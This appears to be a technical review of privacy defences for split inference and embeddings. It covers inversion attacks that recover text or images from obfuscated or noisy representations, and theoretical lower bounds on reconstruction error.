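| TextObfuscator (ε = 3) | Pulls similar tokens together and adds noise | 90.7 | 79.3 | 91.6 |
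| ObfusLM (ε = 3) | Shuffles the vocabulary and blends similar tokens | 89.8 | 72.4 | 82.7 |
| ObfusLM (ε = 0.1) | The same, more strongly | 86.4 | 26.2 | 73.5 |

DeepInvert gained little or nothing against Santext and Custext. Once the client replaces "film" with "movie", the original word is gone from that position, and an attacker can only guess it from the context. ObfusLM moves each embedding far from its original place but largely preserves the distances between tokens because the model needs them to do its task, and DeepInvert could use those distances too.

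The 73.5% applies to prompts that the attacker has saved and included, without labels, in the training data. A server can do this with any prompt it receives. For prompts that arrive after training, recovery was 54.5% with 1,821 other obfuscated sentences to learn from, 40.2% with 50, and 34.4% with none. When the attacker made the shadow data from Wikipedia instead of film reviews, recovery of the saved prompts fell to 47.1%. A client who sends little text, on topics the attacker can't predict, is harder to attack but still far from safe.

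ObfusLM protected text no better with large models. On medical exam questions, DeepInvert recovered 80.4% of tokens from Llama3-8B and 85.2% from Qwen3.5-27B, compared with 45.7% and 57.5% for InvBert. Huang and colleagues had GPT-5.6 mark sensitive tokens, such as diagnoses and measurements, and DeepInvert recovered 83.9% of these from Qwen. Despite this weak protection, ObfusLM lowered the answers' word overlap with the reference answers from 0.96 to 0.35, on a scale from 0 to 1.

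Recovered medical text can contain misleading errors. In one example using Llama, the attack correctly recovered the patient's age, the emergency visit and the drug fluoxetine, but it changed "major depressive disorder" to "minor depressive disorder" and gave a temperature of 99°C. An attacker would learn that the patient has depression but couldn't rely on the details.

### Where noise holds

The other three defences add random noise to the hidden states. Each first rescales the states, because the same amount of noise hides small numbers better than large ones. DPNR limits each number separately, which is weaker than limiting all of them together. With DPNR at ε = 10, DeepInvert recovered 77.3% of the tokens in film reviews.

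DPNR's protection also varied by model. At ε = 15, the typical hidden-state value was about 6.5 times the size of the noise in Llama3-8B but only 1.5 times in Qwen3.5-27B. DeepInvert recovered 95.3% of medical tokens from Llama and 33.1% from Qwen. However, the noise also made Qwen's answers useless, reducing their overlap with the reference answers to 0.04.

CAPE and DP-Forward limit the size of the whole representation before adding noise, and they resisted DeepInvert at their recommended settings. But with either method, the model scored an F1 of 0 at marking the names of people, places and organisations in a text, meaning it found no names correctly. DP-Forward also made text generation useless. On the medical questions, DeepInvert recovered only 8.4% of tokens from Llama under DP-Forward, but the overlap between Llama's answers and the reference answers fell from 0.80 to 0.02.

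On film reviews, by contrast, CAPE and DP-Forward could keep the classifier accurate while limiting how much text an attacker can recover. This makes sense because a review's sentiment is spread over many words, so a classifier can average out the noise. Suppose each of 25 tokens contributes +1 in a positive review and −1 in a negative one, and the noise at each position has a standard deviation of 5. A single token indicates the right sentiment 58% of the time. Averaging all 25 reduces the noise's standard deviation to 1, so the average is right 84% of the time. An attacker who wants the ninth word can't average it with the others, because each position holds a different word. A model that has to mark names or write a reply can't average out the noise this way either, because it also needs the individual words.

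Huang and colleagues could not test AloePri, a recent scheme that replaces words according to a secret table, because its code is not public.

### Learning to remove noise

A company that stores search embeddings can also add noise to them. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 barely affects searches but sharply reduces vec2text's accuracy. Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026) explain in *Denoising-Aware Inversion* that the noise enters vec2text's correction step twice, through the target embedding and through the embedding of each guess. With 768 numbers per embedding, the noise in one embedding has a length of about 0.28, and the noise in the difference between two has a length of about 0.39. As the guess gets closer to the original text, noise makes up more of the difference that the corrector is trying to reduce.

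An attacker would normally train a denoiser on pairs of noisy and clean embeddings. Wang and colleagues assumed that the attacker never sees a clean one. They used a result from 1981, Stein's unbiased risk estimate, to calculate how well a denoiser works from noisy data alone. If z is the clean embedding, y the noisy one, h the denoiser, σ the standard deviation of the noise and d the number of values, then on average

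$$\lVert h(y)-z\rVert^2=\lVert h(y)-y\rVert^2+2\sigma^2\,\mathrm{div}\,h(y)-d\sigma^2$$

The left side is the error the attacker wants to reduce but can't measure. The first term on the right is how far the denoiser moves the noisy embedding. The divergence, div h, adds up how much each output changes with its own input, so it penalises a denoiser that passes the noise straight through.

In an example with one number, an attacker can find the best denoiser setting using only the variance of the noisy values and the known amount of noise. Suppose the clean values have an average of 0 and a variance of 4, and the noise has a variance of 1, so the attacker sees values with a variance of 5. A denoiser that multiplies every value by c has an estimated error of 5(1 − c)² + 2c − 1. At c = 1, which leaves the noise in, the error is 1, the noise variance. At c = 0, which always returns 0, it is 4,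 the variance of the clean values. The error is lowest at c = 0.8, where it is 0.8.

The full attack trains a neural network as the denoiser, trains an inverter on denoised embeddings, fine-tunes the two together, and then trains a corrector that compares only denoised embeddings. Training the denoiser requires only noisy embeddings, but training the inverter also requires the matching texts, so the attacker has to embed their own texts through the protected service. Wang and colleagues used up to seven million texts. An attacker who doesn't know the noise level can estimate it to within about 1% by embedding one text ten times.

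They scored the recovered text with BLEU, which measures the overlap in short word sequences and is 1 for identical texts. On GTR-base, vec2text trained on noisy embeddings scored 0.19, the new attack scored 0.49, and vec2text on clean embeddings scored 0.63. On GTE-base, a different kind of embedding model, the three scores were 0.12, 0.32 and 0.44. When they doubled the noise without retraining the attack, it still scored 0.40 on GTR-base.

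The denoiser removed only 29% of the squared error on GTR-base, but together with the fine-tuning it more than doubled the score. The fine-tuning raised the score from 0.36 to 0.49 even though it moved the denoised embeddings slightly further from the clean ones, because it favoured the directions that the inverter needs to find the words. How close an attacker can get to the clean embedding therefore doesn't show how much text they can recover.

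### Adapters that compress the hidden states

Noorbakhsh, Khalili and Sehatbakhsh's defence uses compression instead of noise, with a small network called an adapter after each of the first four layers on the client. In the version they compare with other defences, an adapter compresses each position's 4,096 numbers to 256 and expands them again, and its output replaces the original states.

It matters that the adapter replaces the states, because many adapters instead add a small correction to the state h they receive, giving h + δ(h). If δ always changes by less than its input does, the adapter is injective and loses no information. For example, if δ(h) = −0.9h, the output is 0.1h, and an attacker can recover h by multiplying by 10. When Noorbakhsh and colleagues tried adapters of this kind, the attacker trained alongside them recovered about 50% of tokens, but a new attacker recovered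 more than 85%.

They trained their own adapters adversarially against a simulated attacker that guesses the token at each position. They tested the adapters on Llama-2-7B and measured utility as perplexity. A perplexity of 33 means the model is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 33 equally likely tokens.

| Text | Tokens recovered without defence (%) | With adapters, simulated attacker (%) | With adapters, fresh attacker (%) | Perplexity without → with adapters |
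|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline reviews | 88.4 | 50.8 | 63.4 | 32.9 → 90.1 |
| Medical questions | 85.1 | 51.0 | 53.7 | 17.3 → 60.1 |
| Legal cases | 94.7 | 51.2 | 53.8 | 10.0 → 11.9 |

The study's comparison with other defences attributes the figures of about 51% to a fresh attacker, but they are identical to the simulated attacker's results elsewhere. The fresh attacker did better on all three datasets. The gap on medical text widened when privacy had more weight, with the simulated attacker recovering 12.5% of tokens and the fresh one 34.8%.

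The legal dataset gave the best result of the three, as recovery fell by about 40 percentage points and perplexity rose only slightly. On the other two datasets, perplexity rose 2.7-fold and 3.5-fold, which means the model became much worse at predicting text. Noorbakhsh and colleagues count any perplexity below 1,000 as usable, a generous limit. Noise did worse in their tests, because the amount that cut recovery on airline reviews to 17.2% raised perplexity to 2,537.

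Compression alone provides little of the protection. A token from Llama 2's vocabulary of 32,000 takes only 15 bits to specify, and 256 numbers of 16 bits each can hold 4,096 bits. Keeping only the 256 directions in which the states vary most, without adversarial training, left recovery at 87.2% on airline reviews. The adapters therefore depend mainly on training against a simulated attacker, so they share the weakness of DeepObfuscator and similar systems.

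Noorbakhsh and colleagues found that the adapters mostly hid rare words and kept common ones. In a legal example, the attacker recovered the phrases "born in" and "lives in" but not the year or the city. In a medical example with a weaker setting, the original question was about patients with "Gangrene" and the reconstruction was about individuals with "gangrene". The scoring counted "Gangrene" as protected because the tokens differ, although anyone reading the reconstruction would learn the diagnosis.

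Their attacks also used texts of at most 32 tokens, and the strongest classifier predicted each token only from the states at its position. DeepInvert's network uses the states at all positions together and trains on the client's own states, but nobody has reported running it against these adapters.

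## Can anyone prove that a transform is hard to invert?

Tests against known attacks can't prove that an obfuscator is safe, as the successful attacks on InstaHide and NeuraCrypt showed, so a proof has to cover every possible attack. Such proofs usually aim for a lower bound on the average reconstruction error, whatever method or computing power the attacker uses. The bound must hold even if the attacker knows the obfuscator and the distribution of likely inputs perfectly, and lacks only the random numbers that the phone drew.

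Researchers have proved lower bounds on how hard some transforms are to invert. They have also proved that an encoding cannot remain useful for many tasks and provide a stronger kind of protection, close to that of encryption.

### What no useful encoding can hide

In their 2020 paper on instance encoding, Carlini and colleagues describe protection as a game. An attacker picks two inputs with the same label, such as photographs of two smiling people. A referee encodes one of them at random and gives the encoding to the attacker, who has to say which photograph it came from. If the encodings are indistinguishable, the attacker is right 50% of the time, as in similar tests of good encryption.

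A useful encoding fails this test because the attacker can use whatever the server can learn from it. Suppose that a server can learn to answer 100 unrelated yes/no questions from the encodings, such as whether the person wears glasses or is indoors, and that each classifier is right only 70% of the time. The two photographs will differ on about 50 of these questions. The attacker runs all the classifiers on the encoding and picks the photograph that matches more of the answers. If the classifiers' errors are independent, this combined guess is right more than 99% of the time.

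The argument needs one encoding that serves many tasks. For a single task, the phone could send only the label. The label "smiling" would be perfectly useful and wouldn't reveal which smiling person sent it, but the phone would have done the classification itself and would not need the server. Carlini and colleagues proved that, for any single task, either the attacker can often win the game or someone can efficiently extract an almost perfect classifier from the encoding scheme. If nobody can learn a task with more than 95% accuracy, an encoding that defeats the attacker allows only about 50% accuracy on encoded data, which is no better than guessing.

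The proven leak is much weaker for schemes that encode a whole training set together. In that setting, the attacker has to tell apart two sets that differ in one example. With 1,000 examples, the theorem guarantees the attacker a success rate of only about 50.03%.

Encodings also protect less than secure multi-party computation, in which the parties learn only the agreed result. A server that holds a hospital's encoded scans can combine them with any other data encoded in the same way and train as many models as it wants. The hospital can't prevent this after sending the scans, because the server needs nothing more from it.

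None of these results rules out protection against reconstruction, which is harder for an attacker than telling two known photographs apart.

### Why differential privacy fits badly

Differential privacy, the best-known formal privacy guarantee, demands the kind of indistinguishability that the theorem rules out. Applied to a single input, it requires that for any two inputs x and x' and any set A of possible outputs,

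$$P(\text{Enc}(x)\in A)\;\le\;e^{\varepsilon}\,P(\text{Enc}(x')\in A)$$

Here Enc is the encoder, including its random noise, and ε sets the strength of the guarantee. At ε = 0 every input produces the same distribution of outputs, so the features contain no information about the input. A larger ε allows the distributions to differ more.

The guarantee limits the server as well as the attacker, since the server's answer is also a guess about the input. If half of the users are smiling, no server can detect smiles with an accuracy above e^ε/(1 + e^ε). This limit is 52.5% at ε = 0.1 and 73% at ε = 1. Reaching 95% requires an ε of at least 2.9, at which the guarantee allows an attacker to tell two chosen photographs apart 95% of the time.

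The guarantee also covers every pair of possible inputs, including a face and a picture of pure static, so the device has to add enough noise for the worst pair. Using CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-18 split in the middle, Maeng and colleagues compared noise set by a form of differential privacy with noise set by how strongly the network responds to actual images. Both methods targeted the same lower bound on the MSE of attackers who use no prior.

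| Floor on the MSE | Accuracy with noise fitted to the network (%) | Accuracy with differential privacy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 93.1 | 64.6 |
| 0.0001 | 93.1 | 56.7 |
| 0.001 | 92.5 | 46.5 |
| 0.01 | 87.5 | 33.0 |

With pixels between 0 and 1, an MSE of 0.01 means a typical error of 0.1 per pixel, which leaves most pictures recognisable. By that point, differential privacy had already lowered accuracy by 60 points. The comparison is slightly unfair to differential privacy, because its guarantee also prevents leaks other than reconstruction.

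### The error of the best possible attacker

Every floor on the MSE is an estimate of the same quantity. An attacker who knows exactly which inputs fit the observed features z, and how likely each one is, does best by guessing their average, as inverse networks roughly do. The remaining error is the spread of the possible inputs around that average:

$$\xi=\frac{1}{d}\,\mathbb{E}_z\bigl[\mathrm{Tr}\,\mathrm{Cov}(x\mid z)\bigr]$$

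Here d is the number of values in the input x, such as the number of pixels. Cov(x|z) is the covariance matrix of the inputs that fit z, and the trace, Tr, adds up the variances on its diagonal. 𝔼 is the average over all features the phone might send.

Nobody can calculate ξ for photographs, because that would require a list of every photograph that fits a given set of features. Researchers instead prove lower bounds on ξ that they can estimate, and three such results have appeared since 2023.

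### The conditional-entropy bound

Xia, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Insights in Model Inversion Robustness and Conditional Entropy Maximization*, proved a floor that depends on the conditional entropy H(x|z), which measures how uncertain the input remains to someone who has seen the features:

$$\xi\;\ge\;\frac{1}{2\pi e}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{2H(x\mid z)}{d}\right)$$

The proof has three steps:

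1. Among all distributions with a given covariance, the Gaussian has the highest entropy. So if the entropy is high, the covariance can't be small.
2. A Gaussian's entropy depends on the product of the variances along perpendicular directions, while the MSE depends on their sum. The geometric mean of several positive numbers is never larger than their ordinary average, so a large product forces a large sum.
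3. The logarithm is concave, so the inequality survives averaging over all possible features.

Suppose the features reveal only that a pixel lies in a range 0.1 wide, with every value in it equally likely. The entropy is the natural logarithm of 0.1, or −2.30, and the formula gives a floor of 0.00059. The best attacker guesses the middle of the range and has an MSE of 0.00083. The floor is valid but about 30% below the attacker's error, because the pixel's distribution is uniform, not Gaussian.

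For a real network, Xia and colleagues write H(x|z) as H(x) − I(z; ẑ), where ẑ stands for the features before the phone adds noise. They estimate the second term by sorting the features into k clusters, each with a Gaussian shape:

$$I(z;\hat z)\;\le\;\sum_{i=1}^{k}\pi_i\left(-\log\pi_i+\frac12\log\frac{|\Sigma_i+\Sigma_p|}{|\Sigma_p|}\right)$$

Here π_i is the share of inputs in cluster i, Σ_i is the covariance within that cluster, Σ_p is the covariance of the noise, and the bars denote determinants. The first term is the information about which cluster an input belongs to, and the second is the information about detail within the cluster that survives the noise. A single feature with variance 1 and added noise of variance 0.01 leaks up to ½ log 101, or 2.3 nats (3.3 bits).

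The other term, H(x), is the entropy of photographs in general, which Xia and colleagues could not calculate, so they replaced it with a constant. Their formula can therefore rank encoders but can't guarantee a particular error. On CIFAR-10, they trained a VGG11 network several times with different amounts of noise, and the error of an inverse network grew roughly exponentially with the estimated entropy, as the formula predicts. They also used the estimate to train better obfuscators.

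*From Pixels to Privacy-Sensitive Features* (2026) addresses the missing constant in a related problem, reconstructing training examples from a model trained with noise. It starts from the same entropy formula but estimates the data's entropy from a sample, with 95% confidence. It also divides the floor by the error of an attacker who has only the prior, so a ratio of 1 means the trained model doesn't help the attacker.

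The entropy formula gives a weak floor for large images because they have many directions with almost no variation, which lower the geometric mean. *From Pixels to Privacy-Sensitive Features* therefore rotates the data, divides it into small blocks and calculates a squared-error floor for each block. The calculation has to count the whole leak against every block, which lowers the floor more when blocks are smaller. A leak of 10 bits multiplies the floor by 0.87 for blocks of 100 numbers and by 0.25 for blocks of 10, so the method searches for the block size that gives the highest floor.

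### The Fisher-information bound

Maeng and colleagues instead began by asking how much the features change when the input changes slightly. If a phone sends gx plus noise with a standard deviation of σ, a change of 1 in x moves the output by g, and the Fisher information is g²/σ². With g = 1 and σ = 0.1, the Fisher information is 100, so an attacker who uses no prior has an MSE of at least 1/100.

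For a network with many inputs and outputs, the Fisher information is a matrix:

$$I_e(x)=\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,J(x)^{\top}J(x)$$

The Jacobian J(x) is a table of how much each feature changes per unit change in each input value. The formula requires a smooth network with random noise added to its output. Maeng and colleagues therefore replaced ReLUs with a smooth alternative and max pooling with average pooling.

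Earlier bounds of this type covered only unbiased attackers, whose guesses are right on average for every input. An attacker with a prior is biased. Someone who always guesses the average face, for example, has a limited error however noisy the features are. Maeng and colleagues covered all attackers by using the van Trees inequality, which adds the information in the prior to the information in the features:

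$$\xi\;\ge\;\frac{d}{\mathrm{Tr}\bigl(\mathbb{E}[I_e(x)]\bigr)+\mathrm{Tr}(S)}$$

The matrix S measures how sharply the probability of an input changes as the input changes. If π(x) is the probability density of the inputs and s(x) is the gradient of log π(x), then S is the average of s(x)s(x)ᵀ. For a single Gaussian value with variance v, S is 1/v. For the noisy number above, the floor is 1/(100 + 1) = 0.0099 if x has variance 1. If x has variance 0.001, the floor is only 1/(100 + 1,000) = 0.0009, because the attacker could guess x well without any features.

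In a test of the formula on artificial Gaussian data, where S is known exactly, an attack without a prior matched the older limit and an attack with a prior went below it. Neither went below the new lower bound.

Photographs are harder because nobody knows their probability density. Maeng and colleagues added random noise to the photographs to smooth the distribution, then trained a network to estimate s(x). With a noise level of 0.25, none of their attacks got below the floor. With 0.01, an attack on CIFAR-10 did, so the estimate of the prior was wrong. They recommend using the floor as a guideline when S is only an estimate.

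### The spectrum-aware bounds

The 2023 formula adds up the information in all directions before turning it into an error. One very well-preserved direction can therefore pull the whole floor down, even if the encoder almost erases the others. Hwang and colleagues (2026) avoid this by using a matrix form of the same inequality:

$$\xi\;\ge\;\frac{1}{d}\,\mathrm{Tr}\Bigl(\bigl(\mathbb{E}[I_e(x)]+S\bigr)^{-1}\Bigr)$$

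This formula converts the information in each direction into an error, then averages the errors. If the encoder preserves every direction equally and the prior is also even, the two formulas agree. Otherwise, the newer floor is higher.

Take two independent inputs, each Gaussian with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The phone multiplies the first by 1 and the second by 0.01, then adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to both. The first output is a clear copy, and in the second the signal is ten times smaller than the noise. The calculation goes as follows:

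1. The Fisher information is 1²/0.1² = 100 for the first input and 0.01²/0.1² = 0.01 for the second.
2. The prior adds 1 to each, which gives 101 and 1.01.
3. The 2023 formula divides 2 by the sum, 102.01, and gives a floor of about 0.02.
4. The 2026 formula inverts each number, which gives 0.0099 and 0.9901, and averages them. The floor is 0.50.

The best attacker reaches this floor exactly by multiplying each output by 0.99. This estimates the first input well, with an error of 0.0099. The estimate of the second input is always close to 0 and has an error of 0.9901, little better than ignoring the output. An attacker without a prior would multiply the second output by 100 to undo the shrinking, but this would also multiply the noise by 100 and produce an average error of about 50 over the two inputs.

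The conditional-entropy formula gives 0.10 for the same encoder, if the true entropy is known. For Gaussian inputs and a linear encoder like this one, the three formulas are three ways of averaging the same remaining errors, 0.0099 and 0.9901:

| Bound | Kind of average | Floor |
|---|---|---|
| Maeng and colleagues | Harmonic mean | 0.02 |
| Xia and colleagues | Geometric mean | 0.10 |
| Hwang and colleagues | Ordinary mean | 0.50 |
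| Error of the best attacker | | 0.50 |

Only the ordinary mean matches the definition of the MSE, and the other two react strongly to a single small error.

### Floors without noise

Many obfuscators add no noise. The Fisher information is then infinite in every direction that the encoder preserves, so the 2023 floor is zero. Hwang and colleagues proved a floor for this case that uses only the directions the encoder discards:

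$$\xi\;\ge\;\frac{1}{d}\,\mathrm{Tr}\Bigl(\bigl(U^{\top}SU\bigr)^{-1}\Bigr)$$

The columns of U are perpendicular directions along which any input can change without changing its features. So the attacker's reconstruction can't depend on the input's position along these directions. The attacker can estimate that position only from the prior and the rest of the features.

If the second gain and the noise in the example are both zero, the phone sends the first input exactly and nothing about the second. U is the direction of the second input, S is 1 in that direction, and the floor is ½ × 1 = 0.50. The best attacker copies the first input and guesses 0 for the second, so its errors are 0 and 1, which average 0.50.

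The prior can make a discarded direction easy to guess. Suppose the two inputs are neighbouring pixels with a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, and the phone sends only their sum. The discarded direction is their difference. The variance along U is only 0.1, so the floor falls to 0.05. An attacker can reach this floor by estimating each pixel as half the sum.

Discarding a direction also protects better than noise when a phone sends the same input many times. Each noisy release adds Fisher information, so over 100 releases of the noisy example, the information about the second input rises from 0.01 to 1 and the floor falls from 0.50 to 0.25. Without noise, the 100 releases are identical, so the floor for the discarded input stays at 0.50.

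The noise-free formula is fragile in practice because it depends on a choice of which directions count as discarded. Strengths estimated from a limited number of images are rarely exactly zero, so Hwang and colleagues treat a direction as discarded if its strength (the squared gain, for a linear encoder) is below 0.0001 times that of the strongest one. When they raised the threshold to 0.01, attacks got below the supposed floors. With a threshold of zero, the floors always held but were very low.

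The proof no longer holds even at the recommended threshold. If the second gain is 0.005 and there is no noise, its strength is 0.000025, so the method treats the second input as discarded and reports a floor of 0.50. An attacker with exact numbers can multiply the second output by 200 and recover both inputs perfectly. Rounding would prevent some of this recovery in a real system, but the proof does not account for it.

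### Similarity measures other than MSE

Hwang and colleagues extended their bounds to any measure that converts both pictures into lists of numbers, with a smooth function Ψ, and takes the squared distance between the lists. LPIPS and the distance between CLIP embeddings both work this way. For an encoder without noise, the floor is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\Psi(\hat x)-\Psi(x)\rVert^2\;\ge\;\frac{\bigl(\mathbb{E}\,\lVert J_\Psi P\rVert^2\bigr)^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert t\rVert^2}$$

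Here x̂ is the reconstruction, J_Ψ is a table of how strongly the measure responds to each input value, and P keeps only the directions that the encoder discards. The term t combines the curvature of the measure with the prior in those directions. The numerator grows when the encoder discards what the measure compares, so an obfuscator can have a high floor on one measure and none on another. In the noise-free example with two inputs, a measure that compares only the second input has a floor of 1, the full variance of that input. A measure that compares only the first has no floor, because the phone sends that input exactly.

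### How tight the 2026 bounds are

Hwang and colleagues tested their formulas on artificial Gaussian data, handwritten digits from MNIST and photographs from CIFAR-10. They used linear encoders with different numbers of outputs, as well as the first layers of trained and untrained image networks. One attack searched for a matching input with a diffusion model as its prior, and another trained an inverse network.

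On Gaussian data with linear encoders, the best attack's error exactly equaled the MSE floor. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, no attack's error fell below the floors at the recommended threshold, and for random linear encoders the gap between error and floor was mostly small. The 2023 formula was tight only when the encoder had noise and many more outputs than inputs. When the encoder preserved some directions much better than others, the new floor rose with the attackers' error while the old one stayed flat, although on real images the new floor was also well below the attackers' error.

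For deep networks, the floors were fairly close to the attackers' errors at early splits, especially with random weights. At middle and late splits they were well below those errors, especially after training, and the gap was wider still without noise. Hwang and colleagues suggest that either the formula does not capture all the protection from depth or their attacks were too weak. They ran only the search attack on the deep encoders, because training an inverse network for each would have taken too long, and they tested 16 images per encoder.

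The formula depends on how the features respond to small changes in the input, so it misses the protection that comes from confusing inputs that are far apart. Suppose an encoder squares a Gaussian input with a variance of 1 and adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The attacker can't tell x from −x, so the best guess is always 0 and the MSE is 1. But the output changes quickly with x almost everywhere, so the average Fisher information is 400 and the formula gives a floor of only 1/401, or about 0.0025. A deep network can merge many distant inputs like this. A low floor therefore doesn't prove that a transform is easy to invert, and Maeng and colleagues warn against ranking systems by their floors alone.

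The LPIPS lower bounds also held, but they were looser. Once an encoder had far fewer outputs than inputs, reducing the outputs further barely changed the bounds, so they couldn't be used to tell which of two such encoders protects better.

### Where a proved floor offers no protection

All these floors apply to the error averaged over inputs, so some people's data may be much easier to reconstruct. In the noise-free example, the attacker guesses 0 for the second input. About 8% of people have a value between −0.1 and 0.1, and for them the error is at most 0.005, a hundredth of the floor. Maeng and colleagues explain that no floor of this type can cover one fixed input, because an attacker who always guessed that input would have no error on it.

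The proofs also depend on an estimate of S. Hwang and colleagues took theirs from a public diffusion model, which has learned how the probability of a picture changes with its pixels. Mathematically, S must be at least the inverse of the data's variance in every direction. Their estimate was too small in a few directions, though less often and by less than the 2023 method's estimate. Underestimating S makes the calculated floor too high.

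Like Maeng and colleagues, they had to add random noise to the pictures, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The floor then applies to the noisy picture, so it includes the attacker's error in reproducing the noise, which has a variance of 0.01. If an encoder discards 90% of the directions, this error alone makes the floor at least 0.009, even if an attacker could restore the clean picture perfectly.

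A floor on the MSE doesn't limit attribute leakage. If the private fact in the example is whether the first input is positive, an attacker who receives that input exactly is always right, while the average error remains 0.50. Similarly, when Maeng and colleagues applied their method to DistilBERT, a small language model, an attacker could still recover "charming" and "often affecting journey" from a film review at a Fisher floor of 1, though the rest of the recovered text was garbled.

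Sometimes the information an encoder must keep for its task is enough to reconstruct roughly what the input looked like. Hwang and colleagues averaged all the MNIST images of each digit and found that the average 7, 1 or 0 looked much like any particular one. An encoder for digit recognition has to preserve the digit's identity, which is only 3.3 bits, and an attacker can use that to produce a good likeness. They conclude that any paper claiming to prevent such reconstruction while keeping high accuracy probably used a weak attack. The average CIFAR-10 cat, by contrast, doesn't look like any particular cat.

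An MSE is hard to interpret by itself, so they propose comparing the floor with its ceiling, the value it would have if the features contained no information. Their score is the natural logarithm of the ceiling divided by the floor, so lower is better and 0 means no leak. In the example, the ceiling is 1 and the floor is 0.50, which gives 0.69. Most reconstructions with scores below 0.01 showed little of the original, but some MNIST digits remained readable at 0.005. The safe score depends on the data, so developers still have to find it by running attacks.

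### Metric differential privacy and PAC privacy

Metric differential privacy weakens the usual guarantee to keep the data more useful. It replaces ε with ε times the distance between the two inputs, so similar inputs stay hard to tell apart but very different ones may be easy to tell apart. With ε = 1, the probability of any output can differ by a factor of at most 1.6 for two faces at a distance of 0.5, and at most 22,000 at a distance of 10.

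Maeng and colleagues object that nobody knows which distance corresponds to a private difference. Designers often measure distance between codes in a network's latent representation, where a distance of 0.5 has no plain meaning. Hwang and colleagues add that if the device adds noise after a neural network, it needs to know the most that the network can stretch the distance between two inputs. Calculating this exactly is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast for large networks. A safe overestimate avoids the calculation but makes the device add more noise than necessary.

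*PAC Privacy* (2022) defines privacy by how hard it is for any attacker to recover the data to a chosen accuracy. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". A program runs the processing many times on data drawn from a given distribution and calculates the guarantee from the results, with as much statistical confidence as the user wants. The guarantee applies to that distribution rather than to the worst possible input. The program doesn't need to know how the processing works, which suits neural networks, and the guarantees combine simply over several releases. In *Formal Privacy Proof of Data Encoding*, Xiao, Suh and Devadas (2024) applied this line of work to encodings for model training, and report a better balance of utility and privacy than earlier methods of accounting for leaks.

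Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that PAC privacy allows a more general bound than theirs, but they object that these results remain theoretical and that nobody has compared the PAC bound with realistic attacks. The guarantee also depends on the distribution used in the simulation, so a guarantee calibrated on adult chest scans doesn't automatically cover children's scans.

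## What makes a transform resist inversion, and what does it cost?

The lower bounds in the previous section rise when an encoder discards directions of the input or covers them with noise. Designers do both, and many also send fewer numbers. Each measure reduces accuracy somewhat, and developers can test whether each one works.

### Discarding what the task does not use

Part of what the server's network receives has no effect on its output. In 2021 Samragh and colleagues worked out which part a phone can delete without losing accuracy, and what to delete next if the user accepts a small loss. Their method calculates the singular value decomposition of the weight matrix in the server's first layer. This gives a set of perpendicular directions in the features and how strongly the layer responds to each.

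Suppose the strengths are 3, 1, 0.1 and 0, and a picture's features have a component of 1 in each direction. Deleting the fourth component changes nothing on the server. If the user accepts an error of 0.5 in the layer's output, the phone can also delete the third, which causes an error of 0.1. Deleting the second would raise the error to about 1, so the phone only shrinks it from 1 to 0.51, which brings the error to the limit. Samragh and colleagues proved that deleting the weakest components first is best when the components are independent Gaussian variables with equal variance. Each component then contains the same amount of information, so the phone should delete the ones that matter least to the server. They trained the network to produce features that nearly meet these conditions.

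The method doesn't need to know which attribute is private. Samragh and colleagues tested it with attackers who knew both halves of the network and trained on the obfuscated features. At every split point, the attackers did worse than without obfuscation, and task accuracy fell by at most 1%. In one test, the phone kept a single component for a smile detector. Attackers became much worse at detecting gender, makeup and lipstick, but they could still detect high cheekbones and an open mouth, which usually go with a smile. A network trained adversarially to hide gender succeeded, but attackers could still detect makeup and lipstick.

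To test such a design, a developer can change the features along a deleted direction and check that the released numbers stay the same. They should then train new attackers on several attributes, including some related to the task. Samragh and colleagues used only one small architecture for their attackers, so a larger network might have recovered more.

### Discarding what the attacker cannot guess

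Deleting a direction protects it only if the attacker can't predict it from what remains. The difference between two neighbouring pixels is usually easy to guess, as in the earlier examples, but their sum is not. If both pixels are 0.9 and the phone sends only their difference, 0, the attacker knows the pixels are equal but not how bright they are. Guessing mid-grey (0.5) for both gives an MSE of 0.16.

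Deng, Lu and Duan (2025), in *InfoDecom*, drop the part of a picture that is harder to guess. Their defence has three steps:

1. Convert each block of 8 by 8 pixels into 64 frequency coefficients, as JPEG does. Delete the ten largest, which describe overall brightness and broad shapes, and keep the 54 that describe fine detail.
2. Train the phone's layers with a penalty on the distance between the features of randomly paired pictures, so that different pictures look more alike to the server. The usual classification error keeps the features useful.
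3. Add Gaussian noise, with the amount set by a formula that gives a lower bound on the reconstruction error.

The order matters because the noise has to cover whatever the phone still sends. Deng and colleagues tested a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with only its first convolutional layer on the phone, where features are easiest to invert. The full defence reached 73.3% accuracy and an MSE of 0.0843. Without the first step, the formula required more noise, and accuracy fell to 62.7% for almost the same MSE, 0.0849. The other two steps made little measurable difference, as the MSE fell only to 0.0826 without the noise and to 0.0835 without the penalty.

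An accuracy of 73.3% is much lower than the 93.1% that Maeng and colleagues' ResNet-18 reached on the same photographs with very little added noise. The protection is also partial. When Deng and colleagues kept only 18 coefficients, the classifier did no better than guessing and the attack's MSE was 0.2492, which is probably what an attacker who knows nothing about the picture would score. Compared with that score, the attack on the full defence still removed about two-thirds of the error. Deng and colleagues tested only one type of attack, the inverse network from 2019.

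MSE also favours this design. An attacker who recovers every outline but gets the brightness wrong has a large MSE, even if the picture is recognisable. The P3 photo-sharing system published only small JPEG coefficients, and a network still identified 97% of the faces. Deng and colleagues aimed to make pictures unrecognisable to people and did not test whether a network could identify anyone. A better test is to train one network to predict the deleted coefficients from the released features and another to identify the person.

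### Fresh noise and repeated releases

Noise hides a feature only until the attacker has seen enough releases of it. If a phone sends the same features n times and adds independent noise with variance σ² each time, the sum of the n noise values has variance nσ². Dividing by n to get the average divides the variance by n², so

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{average noise})=\frac{n\sigma^2}{n^2}=\frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

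Averaging n releases of the same feature, each with independent noise, reduces the noise's standard deviation from σ to σ/√n, so 100 releases leave a tenth of it. Suppose a feature is 0.2 higher for one of two equally likely inputs, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. The attacker picks the right input 54% of the time from one release, 84% from the average of 100, and 98% from the average of 400. To give the same protection over 100 releases as over one, the phone must add ten times as much noise to every release.

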